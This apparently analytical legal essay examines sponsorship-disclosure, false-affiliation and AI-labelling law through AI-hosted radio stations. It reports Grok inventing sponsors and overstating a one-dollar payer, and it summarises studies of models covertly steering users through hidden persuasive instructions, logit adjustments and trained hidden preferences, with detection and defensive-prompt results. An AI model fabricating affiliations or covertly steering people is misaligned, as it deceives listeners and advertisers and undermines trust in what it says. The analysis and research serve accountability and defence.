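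The FCC's news distortion policy covers deliberate falsification of the news. The distortion must concern a significant event, and the agency looks for evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an internal memo, that the licensee's management was involved. The policy doesn't cover a sponsor credit between songs, because the credit is not news. Even if the agent reported in a bulletin that xAI had signed a deal with the station, the story would probably be too minor to count as a significant event, and no manager would have ordered it.

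The contest rule could apply if an agent promises that a crypto sponsor will give a listener $500. The licensee would then have to run the contest substantially as announced and find the prize money elsewhere.

Beyond these specific rules, a licensee must serve the public interest, and the FCC can consider serious misconduct when the licence comes up for renewal. But the FCC's rule on truthful statements protects the agency rather than the audience, so listing an invented sponsor in a report to the FCC could be riskier for a licensee than announcing it to thousands of listeners. The FCC generally lets the FTC take the lead on deceptive advertising.

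### Laws against false affiliation

Several laws deal directly with businesses that claim a connection they don't have:

| Law | Relevant false claim | Whose choices or interests count | Who can take action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Any material deception in commerce | Consumers, including small businesses buying a service | FTC |
| FTC impersonation rule | Affiliation with a business, including sponsorship by it | Anyone choosing or dealing with goods or services | FTC |
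| Lanham Act, section 43(a) | Sponsorship or approval by another party; false advertising | The named company, or a business that loses sales or reputation | Those businesses |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 6(1)(c) | Sponsorship or approval of a trader or product | The average consumer | Authorities, competitors and consumer bodies, depending on national law; harmed consumers can seek remedies |
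| The same directive, Annex I, point 4 | Approval, endorsement or authorisation by a public or private body | No proof of any effect on consumers needed | The same parties |

#### The FTC impersonation rule

The FTC's impersonation rule, 16 CFR 461, took effect in April 2024 and is aimed mainly at fraudsters who pretend to be a government office or a well-known company. According to an FTC summary, it also prohibits misrepresenting affiliation with a business, "including endorsement or sponsorship by" that business. Announcing an invented sponsor closely fits that wording.

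Section 5 already prohibited such deception. The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2024) explains that the agency wanted a better way to recover money because a 2021 Supreme Court decision had ended its long-standing method of getting refunds for consumers. When someone violates a rule, the FTC can seek refunds faster and can also seek civil penalties. AGG's *FTC Enforcement Priorities*, a 2026 law-firm review, puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, per day.

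Some commenters thought the draft rule was too broad. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a nonprofit, argued that a literal reading would make it illegal to go to a Halloween party dressed as a Microsoft executive. William MacLeod pointed out that a claimed affiliation can be false but too unbelievable to deceive anyone. The FTC responded by limiting the rule to material misrepresentations "in or affecting commerce". As reproduced by CustomsMobile, the rule defines "materially" as "likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". The person does not have to be a consumer, so the definition seems wide enough to include a company buying airtime.

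The closest precedent is a case against Click Profit, which sold people online shops that an AI system would supposedly run for them. The FTC (2025) cited the impersonation rule in its complaint. Click Profit claimed ties to companies such as Nike and Disney, and the FTC alleged that these claims helped persuade customers to pay tens of thousands of dollars each. A federal court temporarily halted the scheme. The FTC used the rule again in April 2026, when it obtained a restraining order against a student-loan debt relief company in a case involving a false link to the US Department of Education (*Consumer Protection Download*, 2026).

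Click Profit's customers had an obvious reason to care whether Disney was involved. Materiality is much harder to show for Grok's listeners because the stream was free.

#### Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, does not require a registered trademark. Its first part allows lawsuits over statements likely to confuse people about whether someone else sponsors or approves a business's goods, services or commercial activities. Its second part covers false advertising about the nature or qualities of what a business offers.

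Consumers cannot sue under either part. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), a false-advertising case, the Supreme Court limited such suits to plaintiffs whose commercial interest in reputation or sales the falsehood had damaged. It added that a business misled into buying an inferior product cannot bring one either. An advertiser that bought airtime because of an invented sponsor would therefore need another claim, such as misrepresentation under state law.

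A false-advertising claim requires proof that the falsehood is material to buyers, but in trademark claims about sponsorship, courts usually ask only whether confusion is likely. The law professors Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna argued in 2010 that this makes trademark law too broad, because people may not care that they are wrong about who sponsors something. Their objection applies well to a radio credit, but a company that wants to stop a station from using its name can currently benefit from the looser test.

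The FTC says in its notice that the impersonation rule leaves other remedies in place. Two trade groups had asked for that assurance on behalf of trademark owners.

#### European law

Under Article 6(1)(c) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a false statement about "direct or indirect sponsorship or approval" of a trader or product is misleading if it is likely to affect a consumer's transactional decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance includes decisions to continue using an online service, for example by scrolling through a feed, among transactional decisions. Staying tuned to a stream might qualify too, which would make materiality easier to show than in the United States. Someone would still have to explain why the sponsor's supposed involvement kept people listening.

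Annex I, point 4 avoids that problem because it bans certain false claims outright. But it mentions only approval, endorsement and authorisation, not sponsorship. The omission probably matters, since Article 6(1)(c) lists sponsorship separately from approval, though one could argue that a company approves of whatever it sponsors. Point 4 would fit much better if the host called itself "xAI's authorised station".

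### Crypto sponsors without names

According to Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026), Grok bragged nonstop about its crypto partnerships. Without a company's name, no business could say that Grok had falsely claimed its sponsorship.

The impersonation rule covers businesses identified only by implication. The FTC's examples include callers who say they are from "card member services" or "the car dealership". Those phrases count because people with a credit card or a car are likely to think of a particular company. "Crypto sponsors" could mean any of thousands of companies, so the rule probably doesn't cover it.

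Section 5 has no such requirement, but the claim must still be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's decisions. A listener cannot buy a token from an unnamed sponsor. The FTC usually presumes that an express claim is material, because a business would not pay to make a claim unless it expected customers to care. That reasoning is weak for an agent whose remarks cost almost nothing and sometimes consist of typesetting code.

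Companies thinking of advertising on the station have more reason to care, because existing sponsors suggest that other businesses judged it worth paying for. If Grok had emailed an exchange claiming that the exchange's competitors were already sponsors, the FTC would have a reasonable case, and a rival station that lost the exchange's business could sue for false advertising. In the EU, a 2006 directive covers misleading advertising aimed at businesses.

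Listeners would be at greater risk if the agent made up a name. A swindler could register a matching website and sell tokens to people who already knew the name from the radio.

### xAI as a sponsor of its own model

xAI is an identifiable company, so its name brings the impersonation rule and the Lanham Act into play. It is less obvious what listeners would do differently. Someone who thought that xAI was funding the station might trust it more, or might decide that it didn't need a listener's dollar. Either reaction could make the claim material, even though the second would cost the station money. The credit could also make listeners more sceptical of Grok's praise for xAI, by suggesting a financial tie where the only real tie is that xAI made the model.

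For xAI, the harm would be to its reputation. A company might reasonably object to people thinking it had sponsored a station that once broadcast a one-word segment. Andon Labs could reply that it needs to use xAI's name to say which model runs the station. Federal courts in California allow this, as nominative fair use, if the user does nothing to suggest sponsorship. Andon Labs could therefore say "This station runs on xAI's Grok" but not "xAI sponsors this station."

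Even so, xAI would have trouble showing much damage. The false credits aired before the public launch, when, as Shimabukuro notes, the stations had almost no listeners. By the time they had an audience, the press was reporting that the sponsors did not exist. A lawsuit would also require xAI to complain about a statement made by its own product, and it would cost more than emailing Andon Labs.

### A dollar's worth of sponsorship

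Calling the $1 payer a sponsor was arguably true, but presenting the payer as a major one was misleading. The 131 mentions would have reinforced that impression even without the word "major". The overall impression matters under both American and European law. Article 6 of the EU directive expressly covers a presentation that deceives consumers even if every fact is correct.

This could matter more to other advertisers than the imaginary crypto companies do, because it concerns price. One dollar bought 131 mentions, so each cost less than a cent. A café that knew this would be unlikely to pay $45 for a month of advertising. If the agent cited the payer to the café as proof of the station's commercial success but left out the price, it would be hiding the most useful fact in the negotiation.

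Whether listeners had anything at stake depends on who paid. If the payer was a private person with nothing to sell, it is hard to see what decision the mentions could have influenced. The impersonation rule would not apply either, since it covers only false links to businesses and governments, although the FTC has asked for comments on extending it to individuals. If the payer was promoting a new investment app, the mentions could make a tiny venture look well financed. The maker of a competing app could then have a false-advertising claim under the Lanham Act, because the Act's false-advertising provision also covers false statements about someone else's business.

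The payer would have little to complain about. It got 131 mentions for a dollar, unless it found the attention embarrassing.

### Satire and puffery

The best defence of Grok is that nobody should have taken its sponsorship claims seriously. Fake sponsors are an old radio joke. For decades, *A Prairie Home Companion* advertised Powdermilk Biscuits, which did not exist, and there was no legal reason to intervene. Many Andon FM listeners knew it was an experiment, and some came to provoke the presenters. Claims of corporate backing from a station with no money could be part of the entertainment.

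The First Amendment gives this defence some support. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, and the main opinion rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected simply because they are false. The FTC also says its impersonation rule does not cover parody or other non-commercial speech.

But a parody has to be recognisable as one. Powdermilk Biscuits had absurd slogans and appeared in a show full of invented people and places. Grok's xAI credit had no such signals, and it named a real company with a plausible reason to pay. Listeners could tell that the presenter was odd, but not which of its statements were false. American trademark law gives artistic works considerable freedom to use real names. That freedom generally ends when the work explicitly misleads people about who endorses it, and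 "Our sponsor is xAI" is an explicit claim of sponsorship.

Puffery is a different defence, for boasts so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer relies on them, such as "the greatest station on the internet". It does not work for a claim that xAI has paid, because that claim is either true or false. It works best for calling the $1 payer a "major sponsor", because the term has no fixed meaning and a station with very little income could honestly use it for a small sum. However, a dollar was only about 0.2 percent of the $505 that Grok's station earned in the weeks after the launch.

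The setting also matters because the opinion in *Alvarez* did not rule out punishing lies told to obtain money, and Andon Labs had told its agents to turn a profit. An unexplained boast between songs may be harmless nonsense, but in an email asking a company to buy airtime it is part of a sales pitch, and the recipient has no reason to think it is a joke.

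## Saying who paid and saying that the host is an AI

Most of Grok's listeners presumably knew they were hearing software, but that did not help them work out whether xAI was paying for its mentions. A sponsor announcement lets listeners allow for the payer's interest in what they hear. An AI label helps them judge how seriously to take a host's talk of its own experience, or decide they would prefer a human presenter.

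Either disclosure can appear without the other. Suppose a meal-kit company pays a station to have its AI host praise the company's boxes. The host could say "I'm an AI, and these boxes are excellent value" without mentioning the payment. It could also say "The makers of these boxes paid for this message" in a convincing human voice and never disclose that it is an AI.

Something like the second case happened in Sydney, where Thy presented a four-hour weekday show on the station CADA for about six months. In 2025 a journalist revealed that Thy was a synthetic voice modelled on an employee of the station's owner. CADA had not told its audience. Even if it had announced every sponsor, listeners would still have thought that Thy was a person.

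### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets it, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

Under the first paragraph, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers a caller on the station's telephone line and a café owner who gets an email offering airtime, but not someone who only listens to the show, because the interaction has to run both ways.

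The Commission adds that an agent should disclose on whose behalf it is acting. The aim is to show who gave the agent its authority, although the disclosure comes close to a sponsor announcement. A caller who was told that the host was an AI acting for Andon Labs would still not know that a café had paid for the next recommendation. The argument that the host is then acting for the café too would be a weak basis for a sponsorship rule, because Article 50(1) itself mentions only the AI.

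Ordinary listeners have to rely mainly on the deployer's duty to disclose deep fakes. Under the Act, a deep fake is a picture, recording or video that an AI made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that people would wrongly take for genuine. A cloned voice like Thy's could easily qualify. An invented host is harder to classify, because its voice may not resemble any existing person's. The Commission includes anyone who "can plausibly exist", which would cover almost any human-sounding presenter. An operator could object that this makes the word "existing" meaningless. The Commission's best reply is that listeners are equally misled whether or not the voice belongs to a real person.

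The operator could also argue that nobody mistakes its host for a person. The Commission accepts that an AI voice for a fictional character in an audiobook is not a deep fake if nobody is deceived about the narrator. An operator whose host calls itself Grok on a station named Grok and Roll Radio could make a similar argument. But the deployer must consider everyone likely to hear the programme, including children and people who know little about AI.

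Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional can use a less intrusive label. A comedy show might qualify, but a paid plug probably would not, since the Commission does not allow this label for a realistic synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product. If listeners are likely to tune in late, the Commission expects the deployer to repeat the label where possible, but it does not set an interval.

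The exception for human editorial control covers only AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as a news article on a station's website. The publisher can omit the label if someone holds editorial responsibility and either a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance, including the facts, or a responsible editor has exercised real control over it. A spelling check or a review by a second AI system is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI substantially rewrites the article after the editor approves it.

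A European station that copied Radio Tel Aviv's method for Odelia, with a person editing every script, could publish the scripts online without a label but might still have to label the voice that reads them. An AI-run station with no human editor could not use the exception even for text on its website.

Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio and to offer a way to detect them. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Listeners cannot hear these marks, and a detection tool would show that the audio is synthetic but not that a café paid for it.

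The Act could apply to Andon FM even though Andon Labs is in San Francisco. The Commission reads it as covering a deployer outside the EU that foresees its output reaching people in the EU, and posting a deep fake on the open internet can be enough. The research exemption covers only systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Andon Labs might call its stations research, but they also sell airtime. A European FM station that only relayed the stream would not be a deployer, because it would have no authority over the AI.

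### Labels in California, New York and Australia

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as Article 50, regulates companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool, embed hidden information about origin in the images, video and audio their systems create, and let users add a visible or audible label. A large speech-generation company could therefore have to offer an audible label, but a station using its voices could decline to add it.

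The state's older bot law, in force since 2019, applies to whoever uses the bot. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, with the intent to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose that they are using a bot are not liable. The law would apply to an agent that posed as a human coffee lover on X to sell coffee. It applies less clearly to an audio stream, because it defines a bot as an automated online account, and it does not apply to a broadcast carried only on FM.

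New York's synthetic-performer law has applied since June 2026. Anyone who produces an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose this. The law exempts audio advertisements, so New York does not require a label when an AI host reads a coffee commercial on the radio, but it does require one if the station runs the same commercial on video and gives the host a realistic human face. The exemption is hard to justify as consumer protection, since a voice alone gives the audience fewer clues that the performer is artificial.

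Australia's commercial radio code deals with the problem at CADA more directly. Since July 2026, it has required stations to tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or presents the news. The code applies to licensed commercial broadcasters, so it would not cover a web-only station such as Andon FM. Australia regulates commercial deals separately, so a station can comply with either set of rules while breaking the other. After the "cash for comment" scandal of 1999, in which talk-radio presenters had taken money for favourable remarks, the regulator required disclosure of sponsors' agreements with presenters of current-affairs programmes.

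No general federal rule in the United States requires broadcasters to announce that a radio host is an AI, and the federal government has tried to limit what states can require. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel unconstitutional disclosures, and asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

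An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the FCC's power to regulate AI models is doubtful. A court could still strike down a labelling law under the First Amendment, and Congress could override one. The FTC's July 2026 proposal on steered AI output threatens these labels less, because it concerns states pushing models away from accurate answers, and the label "this voice is synthetic" is accurate. Sponsorship identification is a federal duty, so a campaign against state laws would not affect it.

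### Sponsor labels and persuasive chatbots

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether labels protect people when an AI is selling to them. They had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books that the software displayed were randomly designated as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

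The researchers also asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of those guesses that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants choosing one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
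| Chat, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference to how many people chose a sponsored book until the researchers told the model to persuade. With the persuasive model, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower when people saw a warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 400 people per group, the true reduction could plausibly be as large as 12 points, so the result does not prove that labels are useless. The two groups also came from separate studies, the unlabelled group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February. Still, more than half of the people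 who received a clear warning chose a sponsored book.

When the model hid its intent to persuade, it used milder methods and persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6 percent noticed any bias. In the openly persuasive chats, the models praised the sponsored books and either added caveats about the others or described them in a few flat words. Those caveats and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book. Labeling the sponsored book does not show people that the model gave another book an unfairly dull description. Some models also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, and Grok's boasts about its sponsors implied the same thing.

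A more detailed disclosure worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure and by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

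The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98 percent of every group recognised this, with or without the label. A label adds little for people who already know that Andon FM's hosts are AI, but Thy's audience might have reacted differently to one.

A station could announce its host's instructions as well as its sponsor by having the host say, "The café paid for this, and I have been told to recommend it." That would be more informative than "sponsored", but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study does not establish that stations should do it, because the study did not test products and its disclosure combined several pieces of information. The disclosure also made participants think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, so few stations would volunteer it.

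### From a chat to a radio audience

The 61 percent figure does not apply to radio. The shopping models could ask what someone liked and tailor their sales pitch, and this personalisation was also a significant predictor of choosing a sponsored book. A radio host gives thousands of people the same pitch and cannot see who is losing interest. Participants also had to choose a book at the end of the chat, while a radio listener may not be shopping and has to remember the product until later.

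In the experiment, the "Sponsored" label stayed on the screen beside the book. A spoken announcement lasts a few seconds, and a listener who is driving or making dinner may miss it. On the other hand, a commercial between two jingles is easier to recognise than a recommendation inside a conversation.

Some of the models' methods would work on air without any personal information. For example, a host could describe the sponsor's meal kit favorably and at length, and mention its rivals only to warn about their delivery fees. A host that people hear every day might also earn more trust than a chatbot they use once, or listeners might tire of it. Salvi and colleagues studied only a single session with e-books, so their experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

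The telephone line at Andon FM is the closest match to the experiment. When a caller asks what to cook tonight, the host can ask about the family's tastes and recommend the sponsor's kit. Other listeners hear a recommendation made for the caller, which may sound more like advice than advertising.

### Steering without a separate advertisement

A paid influence on an AI's output does not have to mention a product. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish four levels of influence. For a meal-kit company, they might work like this on the radio:

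1. **Product mention:** the host recommends the company's boxes.
2. **Framing:** the host spends the week talking about how exhausting it is to cook, without naming a company.
3. **Redirection:** the host sends listeners to a recipe site that sells the boxes.
4. **Preference shaping:** over several months, the host makes paying for delivered ingredients seem normal.

As of May 2026, the major chatbots that carried advertisements displayed them separately from their answers. Qiu and Mei point out that framing leaves no passage to label as sponsored. Section 317 can partly address this. The company has paid for the week's complaints about cooking, so a licensed station would have to name the company each time it airs them. Listeners would then know who paid for the theme, but not what the host would otherwise have talked about. German law avoids the problem by banning paid topics.

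The sponsorship rules are weaker when the money goes to someone further back, such as the company that develops or serves the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it picks one. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes how software can adjust those probabilities while the model runs:

new probability of a word ∝ original probability × e^(λ × score)

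The score reflects how well the word serves the sponsor, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of naming Fanta when it recommends a drink. If the adjustment multiplies Fanta's weight by six and leaves the other words' weights unchanged, the chance rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40 percent. The model can still name any other drink, so no single recommendation looks suspicious.

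Someone who sees only the output cannot distinguish this adjustment from a preference the developer trained into the model. Camargo proves this by showing that an adjustment can reproduce any set of word probabilities, provided the original model gives each necessary word some chance. Even convincing evidence that a host favours Fanta would therefore not show whether the station, the model's developer or a company in between had caused it. Camargo's argument is theoretical and does not show that any company sells such influence. If a drinks company paid the developer and the station received nothing, section 317 would probably not require an announcement, and the operator might sincerely tell listeners that nobody had paid.

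Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, showed that a trained preference can be hard to find. They used training material on unrelated subjects to make a small model favor Fanta, so that the preference appeared mostly when someone asked about drinks. An automated auditor that had not been told what to look for found the preference in 33 percent of its sessions.

They then trained a small add-on to make the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mainly learned the strongest consistent one, the preference for Fanta, and exaggerated it. The auditor now found the preference in every session. The method worked less well for a hidden fondness for owls, where detection rose from 37 to 70 percent. The method also requires the original model and detailed access to the altered one, which an operator that rents a commercial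 model over the internet normally lacks.

Steering through written instructions can be easier to counteract. Earlier in 2026, Wu and colleagues found that most of the 23 models they tested recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the booking site's hidden instructions gently favoured it. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53 percent. When the user's message also asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rates fell to 1 percent for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

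That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the sponsored flight was always more expensive and the user had asked for the cheapest. Telling the model to disregard instructions that favoured sponsored airlines is a fairer test, and it also worked well, with rates of 3.7 and 1.5 percent. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was less effective, with rates of 20.1 and 16.5 percent.

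Maier and colleagues also instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, to a user in financial distress. The open models did so in 95.8 percent of trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers argue that someone in that position cannot easily shop around. They did not test the protective prompts in this scenario.

Radio listeners do not write the host's prompt. A caller to Andon FM could ask for a fair comparison of meal kits, which would benefit everyone listening, but the host might return to its usual pitch after the call. The operator could give the agent a standing instruction to put listeners first. In the flight experiment, a similar instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt reduced sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 percent.

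## What someone must have known or intended

Only some of the rules on paid speech excuse an honest mistake. An operator could make one by telling listeners that nobody paid for a plug when its AI agent had made a deal that no person saw.

| Rule | State of mind required | Leading authority |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5: deception | None | *FTC v. Freecom Communications* (2005) |
| FTC Act, section 5(m): civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule | Actual or fairly implied knowledge that the act is deceptive and prohibited | *United States v. National Financial Services* (1996) |
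| Communications Act, section 503(b): FCC forfeiture (fine) | None if the breach is repeated; otherwise a deliberate act or omission | *Southern California Broadcasting Co.* (1991) |
| Communications Act, section 508: criminal payola | Probably knowledge of the facts | *Morissette v. United States* (1952), on criminal statutes that do not mention intent |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Articles 6 and 7: misleading practices | None | *CHS Tour Services* (2013) |
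| The same directive, Article 5: other unfair practices | None, but the trader must have fallen short of professional diligence | *Deroo-Blanquart v. Sony Europe* (2016) |
| EU audiovisual directive: surreptitious advertising | Intention to advertise, which payment is enough to establish | *Eleftheri tileorasi* (2011) |

### Liability without intent

In *Freecom*, a federal appeals court explained that section 5 exists to protect consumers rather than to punish wrongdoers, so the FTC does not have to prove an intent to deceive. If Grok's xAI credit was likely to affect listeners' choices, it was deceptive whether or not anyone at Andon Labs meant to mislead them.

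Knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks money. To get refunds for deception that breaks no specific rule, the agency must first win an order against the company, then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

Civil penalties for breaking rules such as those on impersonation and fake testimonials also depend on knowledge. In *National Financial Services*, a case about debt-collection letters, the court asked whether a reasonable person would have known of the provision and that the conduct violated it, so an operator who hasn't read the rules can still be penalized.

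European law is stricter about misleading claims. In *CHS Tour Services*, an Austrian travel agency had advertised that it alone could offer certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised this by contract but broke the contract. The Court of Justice held that such a false claim can be misleading even if the trader took every care. Two years later, in *UPC Magyarország*, the Court applied the directive to a cable company that had mistakenly given a single customer a wrong date.

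The directive's more specific bans apply whether or not a trader showed professional diligence, the care that consumers can reasonably expect. Any other practice is banned only if it falls short of that care and distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to. National law can require fault for some remedies. In Germany, a court can order a trader to stop without finding fault, but consumers can claim damages only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently.

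### Willful, repeated and criminal breaches

OpenJurist's *47 USC 503* allows the FCC to fine a licensee that "willfully or repeatedly" fails to comply. The U.S. Code defines an act or omission as willful if it is conscious and deliberate, "irrespective of any intent to violate" the law. A disc jockey who deliberately leaves out a sponsor announcement therefore acts willfully even if he does not know that section 317 requires it.

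An omission is harder to call deliberate when an agent on a licensed station hides a payment that no person knows about. The FCC charged WLS, the Chicago station with the unmarked 90-second spots, with an apparent willful violation. But WLS had sold that airtime itself, so the case does not settle whether a violation is willful when only the agent knew about the payment.

The FCC can often avoid having to prove what a broadcaster knew or intended by showing that the breach was repeated, meaning it happened more than once or continued for more than one day. Congress added that definition in 1982, so two omissions in an hour would now be enough. In 1966, a federal court had refused to enforce a fine for two missing sponsor announcements within the same hour. The radio station KABL relied on that decision when it admitted failing to name a steel company as a sponsor, but the FCC found its omissions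 "clearly repeated" and fined it $2,000.

The FCC has also been unsympathetic to licensees that blame someone else:

- Cunningham, a television company, said that Sinclair had supplied a children's programme with the offending commercials already in it. The FCC replied that every licensee has "nondelegable responsibility" for compliance, according to Next TV's *FCC Proposes Multimillion-Dollar Fines Against Sinclair/Nexstar/Cunningham Stations*. In September 2024 it fined the licensees of more than 100 stations in that case, as the law firm Wiley Rein reported in *Children’s Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters* (2024). Two of the five commissioners dissented.
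- Corr, which held a microwave licence, said that a technician may have unknowingly caused its stations to use the wrong frequency. The FCC answered that licensees are responsible for employees and independent contractors, TV Technology's *Microwave licensee fined 6000 for operation on unauthorized frequencies* reports.
- The cable networks Nick and ABC Family blamed computer and human error for possible breaches of the limits on children's advertising. According to Cablefax's *Bozo No-No*, they paid $1.5 million between them to settle.

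These cases are a better guide when the sponsor paid the station itself than when a record label secretly paid an outside producer, because none of them involved a hidden payment and section 317 requires only reasonable diligence from the station in the second situation.

Criminal payola is different because a prosecutor would probably need to show that a person had a guilty mind. Section 508 sets a penalty but states no general mental requirement. In a table of criminal offences, the FCC lists "Intent; Knowledge" for sponsorship identification and cites section 501. Section 501 punishes people who act "willfully and knowingly", but the U.S. Code's *Penal Provisions; Forfeitures* (2023) limits it to offences with no other criminal penalty, and section 508 has its own.

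A court would probably require knowledge anyway. The defendant in *Morissette* took spent bomb casings from an air force range, believing the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because Congress's silence about intent did not remove the need to prove it. Courts make exceptions for some regulatory offences, especially those protecting health and safety, but payola is not an obvious candidate.

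The FCC has also become more selective about criminal cases. In June 2025 it set criteria for when a regulatory offence should lead to criminal liability (Cole, 2025, *FCC To Screen Regulatory Offenses For Criminal Liability*). The White House order behind the change directed agencies to consider factors including the harm, the possible gain and whether the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

### The defence that nobody knew

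If a regulator complained about Grok's sponsors, the operator's natural reply would be "The model made it up and nobody here knew." As a legal defence, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model produced the false statement, and no person wrote or approved it.
2. No person at the company knew that it was false.
3. The information in the model's emails, notes and accounts does not count as the company's knowledge.
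4. Nobody at the company could reasonably have expected the model to make such a statement.
5. Therefore, the company did not break the rule.

The table tests each premise by assuming it is true. The FCC and payola rules do not cover invented sponsors, so under those rules the false statement is the agent's pretence that a real sponsor has not paid.

| Rule | No person wrote it | No person knew | The model's information is not the company's | Nobody could have expected it |
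|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception | No help | No help | No help | No help with liability, but may prevent refunds |
| FTC civil penalties | Little help | Needed to rule out actual knowledge | Needed to rule out actual knowledge | Needed to rule out implied knowledge |
| FCC forfeiture for a willful breach | Some help | The best argument | Needed if the agent knew of the payment | Little help |
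| FCC forfeiture for a repeated breach | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Criminal payola | Some help | Usually decisive | Needed if the agent knew of the payment | Not needed, since carelessness is not knowledge |
| EU misleading practices | No help | No help | No help | No help with liability, but may reduce a penalty |
| EU professional diligence | Little help | Little help | Little help | Usually decisive |

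The premise about authorship is often true at Andon FM, but only because Andon Labs chose to let the agents write their own material. Air Canada tried a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. According to Desai and Riedl (2025), *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The decision does not bind American or European courts, and the tribunal did not have to decide what a chatbot knows.

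The premise that nobody could have expected the statement is weak. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes fabrication as an inherent feature of language models, which lack a grounded understanding of the words they predict. An operator may not foresee that its agent will invent a crypto sponsor, but it should foresee that the agent may invent facts.

The operator could object that, on this reasoning, everyone who uses a language model has implied knowledge of every falsehood it produces, which would turn a knowledge requirement into strict liability. A fairer test would be whether the operator took reasonable precautions against a known risk. Precautions against false sponsor credits are fairly easy, since a station with one paying sponsor can use ordinary software to block credits for any other. Preventing every false remark in a 24-hour talk stream would be much harder.

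### Imputing an agent's knowledge to a company

The remaining premise, that the model's information is not the company's, concerns imputation, the doctrine by which courts treat a principal (the person or company an agent acts for) as knowing what the agent knows. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires that the fact be material to the agent's duties. If a station's sales manager learns that a record label is paying for plays, the law treats the station as knowing it too, even if she tells nobody. Without this rule, a company could protect itself by encouraging employees to keep bad news to themselves.

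An exception applies when an agent acts against the principal's interests solely to benefit itself or someone else. It may cover a disc jockey who keeps payola and hides it from the station, but it does not cover an AI agent that hides a sponsor and puts the money in the station's account.

Agency doctrine assumes that the agent is a person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software doesn't agree to be under a principal's control, as a legal agent does. Under the Restatement's commentary, computer programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them. Which company would be the principal is a separate question.

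As with editorial responsibility, the best reason to extend the doctrine to software is that a company should not gain a defence by using it instead of staff.

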